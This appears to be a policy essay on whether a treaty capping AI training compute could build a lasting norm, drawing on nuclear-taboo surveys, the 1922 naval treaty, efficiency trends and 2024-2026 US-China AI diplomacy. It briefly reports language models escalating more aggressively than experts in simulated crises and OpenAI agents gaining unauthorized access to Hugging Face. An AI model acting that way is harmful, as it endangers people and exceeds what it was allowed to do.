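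Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, including decades of horror at nuclear war, but this evidently did not make the models reliably restrained in the simulation. However, the games had winners and losers and no real victims, and people also do things in games that they would never do in life. For comparison, Goddard and Larkin describe Reid Pauly's research on American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and experts worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

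These findings matter because a taboo that restrains human leaders may no longer restrain military decisions if governments let AI systems advise on or make them. They are not evidence about whether treaties build norms among people.

### The selection problem

Opinions are easier to study than state behavior, because states tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. This selection effect can be large even with perfect data.

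A treaty that has no effect can appear to work if cautious countries are more likely to join it. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries are cautious, each with a 5 percent chance of engaging in some dangerous activity, and the other 40 are ambitious, each with a 50 percent chance. A treaty against the activity changes no country's behavior, and 54 cautious countries and six ambitious ones join it. On average, 5.7 of the 60 members will engage in the activity, or 9.5 percent. Among the 40 outsiders, the average is 17.3, or about 43 percent. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the treaty cut the danger by more than three quarters.

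A researcher who knew which countries were cautious could solve this by comparing cautious members with cautious outsiders, and would find that both had a 5 percent chance. But researchers can only measure things like wealth, alliances and type of government, not a leader's private intentions. If those intentions affect both whether a country joins and how it behaves, some of the false effect remains.

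Von Stein addressed this problem in her response to Beth Simmons's 2000 work on the International Monetary Fund's treaty. When von Stein's statistical model allowed for unmeasured factors that could influence both a country's decision to sign and its decision to restrict payments, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in 2005. They paired signatories with non-signatories that closely resembled them on measured traits, and still found that the commitment made a difference. Neither method is conclusive, because pairing cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and von Stein's model relies on assumptions about the influence of those traits that nobody can check directly. At the least, the exchange shows that the raw difference between members and non-members exaggerated the treaty's effect.

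The problem would be worse for a training cap, because only a few countries can train the most powerful AI models. If the United States and China both signed, no comparable country would remain outside the agreement.

### What happened when researchers corrected for selection?

The Nonproliferation Treaty is an important case because it restricts the acquisition of a weapon. Countries that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to join, so their restraint doesn't show that the treaty worked. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to accept this kind of commitment, then compared members with nonmembers that had similar inclinations. Members were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

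This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty can restrain development. But few countries have tried to build a bomb, so the result depends on a small number of cases. The treaty also came with inspections, access to civilian nuclear technology and pressure from the superpowers. Any of these could have kept a country from building a bomb without convincing it that nuclear weapons were wrong, and the study did not measure belief.

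Treaties in general have a weaker record. A 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gathered 224 studies of treaty effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The consistent exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties on security, human rights, the environment and similar subjects more effective.

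A training cap is a security agreement, so judging by this record, it would probably fall short of its goals without enforcement. But the average covers very different treaties, and most of them have little in common with one whose members each expect to die if it fails. Enforcement may also be a sign of commitment, since governments are more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to a treaty that governments did not care about would do less than the statistics suggest.

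Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that the successful treaties worked more through socialization and changing norms than through slow legal processes. This supports the idea that treaties can change what governments regard as acceptable. But the researchers inferred this from patterns across many studies and did not measure what officials believed. They mainly asked whether treaties achieved their own aims, not whether a treaty on one activity changed conduct in another.

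### Are norms fixed rules or materials for argument?

Goddard and Larkin think the survey research has a deeper problem, which is that it treats a norm as a fixed rule outside people's control that either constrains them or doesn't. Researchers who study how people contest norms see them as less stable. Several norms usually apply to the same decision, people disagree about what each one requires, and the outcome depends on who builds the larger coalition around an interpretation.

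On this view, an American respondent who chooses to bomb an Iranian city has not necessarily abandoned morality. Respondents often justify nuclear use as self-defense, and the duty to protect one's own soldiers is also a norm. Sagan and Valentino count such answers as evidence of a weak taboo, while Goddard and Larkin see one norm outweighing another and think different arguments might reverse the result. Carpenter and Montgomery's finding that reminding people of the law changes their answers fits this interpretation well.

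Goddard and Larkin's main example is the precise, low-yield nuclear weapon. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with a force as low as 300 tons of TNT, and its guided tail kit may bring it within five meters of its target. They cite an estimate that an attack on China's missile silos with older American missiles would kill three to four million people, while precise weapons might reduce the number to as few as 700. Campaigners strengthened the taboo against using nuclear weapons by condemning them as indiscriminate. Supporters of the new weapons can accept that standard and argue that theirs meet it, which would help to justify breaking the taboo.

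The same could happen with AI. If people supported a training cap because they thought large systems were uncontrollable, a developer could present a huge new system as the first controllable one. A survey taken before that claim was made might show overwhelming support for the cap, but not how people would respond to the claim.

The criticism is persuasive, but it makes the theory harder to test. Researchers can attribute restraint to a strong norm and a lack of restraint to a successful counterargument, so almost any outcome fits the theory unless they say in advance which argument should win and with whom. Goddard and Larkin suggest ways to test it, such as exposing participants to competing norms, asking them to explain their choices, and observing officials in war games. Sagan and Valentino's 2025 experiment already does some of this by making people weigh opposing arguments.

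### What these methods cannot detect

A norm might change too slowly for any experiment to detect. Suppose a treaty moved public opinion by half a percentage point a year. After 30 years the change would be 15 points, nearly as large as the effect of the strongest messages against the nuclear ban treaty. But an experiment would need roughly 157,000 people in each group, compared with about 240 in Herzog and colleagues' study, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

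The share of Americans who thought dropping the atomic bombs on Japan was right fell from a large majority in 1945 to 46 percent in 2015. No experiment can measure how much of that decline came from arms control treaties, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up with or without a test ban. Sagan and Valentino also doubt that the decline means much, since the polls did not ask people to choose between the bomb and an invasion.

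Experiments are especially poor at detecting a treaty's influence on norms that people already accept. If a treaty taught everyone decades ago that an act is wrong, mentioning the treaty today won't change anyone's answer, so researchers would find no effect, just as they would if the treaty had never mattered.

Surveys also have to name the options, which can make them seem more acceptable. The Iran story presented a nuclear strike as one of the president's two serious choices, but a strong taboo would keep most advisers from proposing it. Similarly, if a questionnaire had asked American energy analysts in the 1970s to rate the costs and benefits of generating electricity with underground nuclear explosions, it would have made the plan look more respectable than they thought it was.

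## When could a narrow agreement weaken the wider norm?

A training cap could make people more tolerant of dangerous AI. Nobody has tested this for AI, so the evidence comes mainly from older agreements and research on how quickly training is becoming more efficient. The most instructive precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It stopped a race to build battleships, but the same navies then began competing in cruisers.

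### Does a ban approve of whatever it leaves out?

The licensing effect is the tendency of a partial ban to make whatever it leaves out look permitted or respectable. Jochnick and Normand (1994), in *The Legitimation of Violence*, made this charge against the laws of war, arguing that states had deliberately written them to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition constantly cited international law, and the war gained a reputation as one of the cleanest in history. Yet most independent studies, they wrote, put the civilian death toll above 100,000. (Other estimates of deaths from the bombing itself are far lower.) People assume that a legal war is humane, when it may only follow technical rules. Jochnick and Normand suspected that this assumption had shielded the bombing from criticism and so made it worse.

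That suspicion is hard to confirm, because nobody can observe how the same war would have gone without the laws. Jochnick and Normand also did not condemn the effort to limit war by law, and thought states might still write rules that worked.

Licensing could also occur with a cap on AI training. If outsiders infer from the cap that governments fear the largest training runs, they may also infer that governments are not worried about smaller ones. A company that built a dangerous system with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could advertise it as treaty-compliant, and the governments that chose the limit would find it awkward to object. This effect should be strongest where people can't judge the danger themselves and rely on the rule instead.

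However, most of what a ban leaves out was already legal, so its legality afterward doesn't show that the ban legitimized it. That would require approval of those activities to rise, and sometimes it falls instead. No treaty covered the neutron bomb in 1977, but it drew fierce public outcry. A purpose clause like the one in the MIRI draft would also weaken the company's defense that its work falls outside the ban.

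### From battleships to cruisers

The 1922 treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. President Calvin Coolidge pointed this out to reporters while discussing plans for ten more cruisers, according to the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926* (1926).

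Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard. A September 1925 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported that experts in all the leading powers were designing the fastest and most powerful ships the limit allowed. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that in 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of these large cruisers and Japan was building or planning eight, while the United States had started two of the eight that Congress had authorized.

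Coolidge proposed talks to close the gap. He told Congress in February 1927 that it was "only to be expected" that competition stifled in battleships would show itself elsewhere. The three main naval powers met in Geneva that summer and failed to agree. The Americans proposed a limit of 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, but the British wanted at least 70 cruisers, which the Americans put at about 600,000 tons. By February 1929 the United States had built, begun or authorized 33 cruisers.

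The treaty did affect how people thought about ships it didn't cover, but in a way its supporters wouldn't have wanted. Thomas Butler, chairman of the House naval committee, complained that some powers had "brazenly violated the spirit" of the treaty, according to the Otago Daily Times' *The American Navy* (1926). He said everyone had understood the 5:5:3 ratio to apply to all warships. Because the United States was behind in cruisers, he concluded that it had to build more. Coolidge reasoned similarly after the Geneva talks failed. *America's Naval Policy*, a newspaper editorial held by the National Library of New Zealand, quotes him as saying that "Any future treaty limitation will call on us for more ships."

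The claim to equal status spread from battleships to cruisers, but restraint did not. An AI agreement that set equal limits for the United States and China could have the same result if each came to believe it was entitled to match the other in everything else.

The treaty's limits on battleships also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers, which later replaced battleships as the dominant naval weapon. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that countries had nearly used up their battleship allowances but had barely used their separate carrier allowances. The treaty let each country convert two unfinished or existing large hulls into carriers. The United States converted two battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

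The treaty was not the only cause of these changes. Britain needed many cruisers to patrol its trade routes, and it had experimented with carriers before 1922. Coolidge denied in 1927 that a cruiser race had begun. The treaty also held the battle fleets to about half the size the US Navy's senior advisers had first proposed, which was a large saving even after spending on cruisers.

### Where would AI developers go?

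Developers under a training cap would have several alternatives to a large training run, and they have already begun using some of these without one. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

Another alternative is to spend more computation when people use a model, such as by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the compute thresholds in European, American and British policy and found that none imposes obligations on this stage. In his example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts. This kind of computing is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports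 that the capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general.

Developers under a compute cap could also look for more efficient methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 technical advances behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation researchers used in their published experiments. About half of the advances would have been possible even if no one could use more than eight H100 chips. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the real requirements were probably higher. But Barnett thinks scarcity could push researchers toward methods that suit small systems. If so, a cap would speed up research that makes it less effective, much as the naval treaty encouraged carriers.

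Finally, developers could spread one training run across many small sites. *The Closing Window* considers several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to train this way.

Negotiators can anticipate these alternatives, whereas nobody in 1922 knew how important carriers would become. The MIRI draft restricts post-training and research on efficiency. *The Closing Window* also points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when run with a great deal of computation, developers may need large clusters that inspectors already watch. But every addition makes the agreement broader and harder to negotiate. Rules on use would also be weakest against governments. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology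 that companies already sell, but he judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

### How quickly would a fixed cap lose its meaning?

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a developer who stayed within a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, train a model as capable as one that first took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and developers could match a model at that threshold within about two years without breaking the cap.

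The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only initial training and ended with models from 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gave a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

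MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. The post predicted a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI and Google DeepMind study that put many tests of ability on a single scale, also found faster progress than earlier work did, though its results were broadly consistent with that work.

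The table shows what each rate would mean for a cap that stayed at 10^24 FLOP. Ho calculated the lowest rate from the work of researchers at MIT.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years, the cap allows what first took | Time until it allows what first took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold (MIT results) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold (2024 study) | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
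| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^27 FLOP | 2 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's prediction) | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 years |

These calculations assume that progress would continue at the same rate under a cap, but the MIT work gives a reason to doubt that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

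If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from making training runs larger. A cap would stop that growth and would therefore erode more slowly. This is the best reason to expect slower erosion than the table shows, but the evidence comes from experiments below 10^18 FLOP, which they extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger.

It also leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. For example, developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early model made this way, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models above the cap, so developers would have plenty of large models to train on unless inspectors prohibited the technique.

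### Would people condemn the number or the danger?

*The Closing Window* concludes that members must lower a compute cap if training below it becomes dangerous. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, they would have to cut the cap from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 over three years to keep the permitted ability from rising. If it falls to a tenth each year, they would have to cut the cap to 10^21, which a single H100 could reach in about 12 days. The agreement would then forbid work that hobbyists and university laboratories do, and people rarely see a rule against ordinary activity as a moral one.

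Violations also become harder to detect as training requires fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a training run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Satellites can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but may well miss one with 1,000.

A norm can survive a change in the number used to apply it. When American states lowered the legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers from 0.10 to 0.08 percent, drunk driving remained unacceptable because people object to the danger and treat the number as a measure of it. Similarly, MIRI says that it isn't tied to the particular figures in its own cap and that its aim is to prevent unacceptably dangerous AI.

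But drivers knew the danger of drunk driving from crashes, whereas the public may know about dangerous training runs only from the treaty. If newspapers and governments spent years asking only whether companies had stayed below 10^24 FLOP, people would probably come to disapprove of exceeding that figure rather than of dangerous training itself. This would be less likely if the cap were revised each year, with a public explanation of the danger behind each revision, than if it were left unchanged until it was obsolete.

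### False comfort and open failure

A weak deal can also reduce the pressure for a stronger one. Protest against nuclear weapons faded after testing moved underground in 1963, though activists' turn to the Vietnam War was another cause. With AI, the public might think a compute limit had paused development when it had not. Finke (2026) says in a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, that a compute limit alone would not pause AI even if it were lower than developers' usual runs, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Politicians who had signed the deal would have little reason to correct the public's impression.

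It is hard to prove that a treaty caused complacency, since public alarm often fades without one. A treaty might even prolong attention through regular meetings and a permanent staff. The risk of complacency is greatest when governments present a first step as a solution.

Fourteen years of naval limits do not seem to have created a strong norm against naval competition. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would abandon the limits, and in January 1936 it walked out of the talks to renew them. Americans took this calmly, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement", and the *Los Angeles Times* wrote "So now for a naval race!" If the norm had been strong, Japan's exit should have caused more outrage, although American and British leaders' confidence that they would win a race also helps to explain the calm.

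After some countries broke the treaty limits, others followed. In Somogyi and Blanton's account, Italy's oversized battleships encouraged France to exceed the limits too, and in 1938 the US Congress authorized an extra carrier because other powers had already exceeded them.

Even honest members can look like cheats if they disagree about how to measure. At Geneva in 1927, the British revealed that they had counted their battleships in a different kind of ton. By the American measure, the British fleet was large enough to make the 5:5:3 ratio closer to 6:5:3. A dispute over how to count computing operations at different levels of precision could cause similar suspicion between the United States and China.

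A violation weakens a norm when others see it and do nothing, or copy it. They can reaffirm the norm instead by condemning or punishing the violation.

### Can a temporary rule create a taboo?

Finke examined nine earlier agreements, including nuclear treaties, the Washington treaty and the Paris climate agreement, to see how they end. None sets conditions for the whole agreement to end once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly specify how long they last and how a dissatisfied member can leave.

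He thinks an AI agreement needs more than that, because governments will expect large benefits from resuming development. His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would draw up conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

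A member could also leave at any time on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built leading AI data center so far took about four months. If an outsider began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would drop the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

A fixed term fits poorly with a taboo, because people who regard an act as unthinkable do not agree to reconsider it in five years. A company that expects the limit to expire can also spend the time preparing for a much larger run. The problem is worse for Finke's agreement because he assumes that members could not shut down each other's chips, so the main reason to obey would be the harm to a violator's reputation. The agreement would therefore rely on disapproval, but a member that waited for the term to end could resume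 without facing any.

A norm against recklessness could survive a temporary cap more easily than a taboo on superintelligence could. Most people think it wrong to sell an untested medicine, and they don't change their minds when regulators approve one. If members raised the cap only after developers had met demanding safety conditions, the decision would confirm that training without such safeguards was wrong. Letting the cap expire on a set date would not confirm this. Members could instead keep the cap until they agreed that the conditions had been met, which would put the burden of proof on those who wanted larger runs. But Finke warns that governments may refuse to join an agreement they can't easily leave, or may violate it later.

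The wording of a withdrawal clause also matters. Under the Washington treaty, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, without stating a reason. The Nonproliferation Treaty requires a departing member to name the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave such reasons when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and many governments still do not recognize its exit. The United States also had to give reasons when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and President Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. A duty to explain does not stop a determined government from leaving, but it gives other governments stated reasons to dispute and keeps withdrawal from looking routine.

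### Are partial agreements steps to fuller ones?

Coolidge defended partial agreements in the same 1927 message that described the cruiser problem. Some governments wanted to limit armies, navies and air forces together, but he feared that insisting on a universal plan would produce nothing. He told reporters that extending the naval limits should come first because "We have a formula for that", and that limiting other weapons would probably be easier afterward (Coolidge Foundation, *Press Conference, February 11, 1927*, 1927).

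He was partly right. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The breakthrough came after the Americans proposed a "yardstick" that would compare cruisers by age and guns as well as tonnage. One American admiral valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch gun. AI negotiators would need a similar measure to compare computation used to train models with computation used to run them, but no accepted measure exists.

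But the extension also provoked opposition in Japan. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) dates the Japanese navy's challenge to the treaty system from the London conference. Japanese officers had long believed they needed 70 percent of American strength, and the battleship ratio gave them 60 percent. A government may tolerate a narrow limit that it considers unfair, then challenge it when others try to widen it.

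Other partial agreements led to stronger ones. The 1899 ban on gas shells had gaps that Germany exploited in 1915, but states eventually banned chemical weapons altogether. The 1985 Vienna Convention mainly committed its members to research and required no specific cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. Finke takes this as a model for deciding on an AI agreement's exit conditions later, but he would impose the restrictions from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

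These successes are not a fair sample, because people have forgotten many partial agreements that never grew. But they suggest that a first step is more likely to lead to another if members see the remaining gap as work still to be done, can measure it, and can close it before rivals come to depend on what the agreement left out. The ozone treaties met these conditions better than the naval ones did.

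The time available may matter most for AI. Negotiators took two years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, and eight to get from the Washington Naval Treaty to the London Naval Treaty. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could after two years train a model that would originally have required 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and after eight years one that would have required 6.6 × 10^27. An AI agreement that expanded as slowly as the naval treaties would therefore stop restraining much long before the next one arrived.

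## Have AI agreements and talks so far begun to build a norm?

No government has agreed to a training cap. The treaties that would impose one are still drafts, so nobody can yet observe how a cap changes attitudes. But since 2024 the United States and China have made several statements about human control of AI, 128 countries have held talks on autonomous weapons, and the heads of leading AI companies have called for slower development. Signs that a norm is forming would be repeated commitments, excuses for breaking them, condemnation of those who do, and restraint that requires sacrifice.

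### Human control of military decisions

After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, the White House said both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Each government could therefore quote the commitment against the other later.

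The statement required almost no change from either side, so its depth, in Downs and colleagues' terms, was close to zero. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China had never publicly proposed automating such decisions. Still, China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and this was the first time the two countries had jointly addressed AI and nuclear weapons.

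A UN vote in December 2025 was less encouraging. The General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not.

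A government can vote against this text and still accept the principle of human control. The text went further than the Lima statement, because it covered the networks that carry information and orders as well as the decision to launch. It also described human control as an interim measure until states eliminate nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers rarely welcome in written texts. Even so, other countries could reasonably doubt that human control is a settled obligation when four of the five officially recognized nuclear powers vote against a demand for it.

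Presidents Trump and Xi took up a broader version in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

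Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview. He first referred to "any" military decision, then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. The last would let a president order an invasion and leave machines to choose every target. Nobody has defined "major", and a commander might take it to mean that smaller actions need no human.

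The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi had spoken in Washington in September of keeping AI's development "always under human control". Neither remark mentions military decisions.

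The American wording has also weakened since 2024, from human "control" to humans being "involved". Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, says the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. One officer checking 1,000 targets around the clock would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many officers presumably shared the work, but a person who approves a machine's suggestions at that speed is involved without having much control.

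Neither government included the Shenzhen understanding in a written statement, as VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted. Other states therefore have no shared text to endorse, and campaigners can quote only a television interview. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define clearly which decisions stay with humans, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said China's military wants AI partly to act faster than its enemies. Waiting for an officer to think through a decision would reduce that speed.

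Meanwhile, American policy was moving toward more autonomy in warfare. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that on September 30 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command could operate within the Shenzhen understanding, depending on what counts as a major action.

### A hotline for AI incidents

Two months before Shenzhen, Trump hosted Xi in Washington. The White House then announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had specified which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other.

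Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI agents had done something similar in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Triolo said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

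A working channel between governments could help a norm develop by leading them to agree on what counts as a dangerous failure. A government that reported its own company's accident to its main rival would be accepting that it owed the rival an explanation. That would be better evidence of a norm than a summit statement, because the admission would be embarrassing and might reveal something about the company's technology. But hotlines also work between governments that share little except a fear of war, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept building nuclear warheads after setting one up in 1963.

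Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support. He believes the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. The new channel covers incidents but not the large training runs that Scher and colleagues propose the two countries report, so a company could double the size of its largest run without either government having to report it.

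The White House also announced that both countries would call AI "super intelligence". This could harm campaigns to prohibit superintelligence while leaving ordinary AI legal, because that distinction is hard to explain if officials use the same word for a chatbot. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and called the technology "almost completely good". Xinhua still wrote "AI" in November, so China may have accepted the new term only as a courtesy.

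### The autonomous weapons talks

Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups define autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework that produced the blinding laser protocol. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

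No country has a veto in the General Assembly. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's, to urge negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

The size of the majority has hardly changed. The first resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the 2025 resolution won 156, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). About 85 percent of the UN's members were in favor from the start, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink give as the tipping point. Most of the states that still don't vote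 in favor either build the weapons or side with a country that does. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2026 one.

American and Russian diplomats have also worked to weaken the wording. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that an expert group agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines autonomous weapons. According to the Ukrainian news outlet RBC-Ukraine, the two delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Less than three months later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This Shenzhen understanding is compatible with removing the requirement only if the understanding doesn't cover individual strikes.

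The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 for their five-yearly Review Conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account, though Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At around 2 a.m. on the last night, a draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

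Nations at the UN talks on AI weapons did not decide whether the planned instrument will be legally binding. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that an expert group has two years to develop it and will recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen less favorably, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

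Russia led the resistance, and diplomats accused it of stalling in bad faith. They said the American delegation looked for a compromise, but Washington had proposed in October to spend five years on a non-binding instrument. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding instrument, Antena 3 reports. France had joined 49 other countries a month earlier in calling human control over the use of force urgent, so it seems to support the principle of human control more than a binding obligation to maintain it.

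China told the conference it was open to a new protocol, weeks after abstaining in New York. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position a calculated ambiguity. She says China favors binding rules "when the conditions have matured". China risked little by sounding flexible in Geneva because it could count on Russia to object.

The talks produced one good sign of a norm. American officials in Geneva declined to support a binding treaty, but they mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. They would have had little reason to bring this up unless they expected other delegations to value it. Some governments argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. In doing so, they also accepted that the weapons need limits, a position much easier to defend than the claim that machines should kill without supervision.

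Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as campaigners against land mines did in the 1990s. They would probably get stronger wording but lose the United States and Russia, whose participation matters most.

### Campaigns against reckless development

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those limits. The organizers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing systems to copy themselves without human approval. With less than a month left, governments have agreed on no such limits. The closest they have come is the Shenzhen understanding, which has no text and no means of enforcement.

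The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, organized by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. This range suggests that the idea has support across parties and professions. But most signatories gave up nothing by adding their names, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

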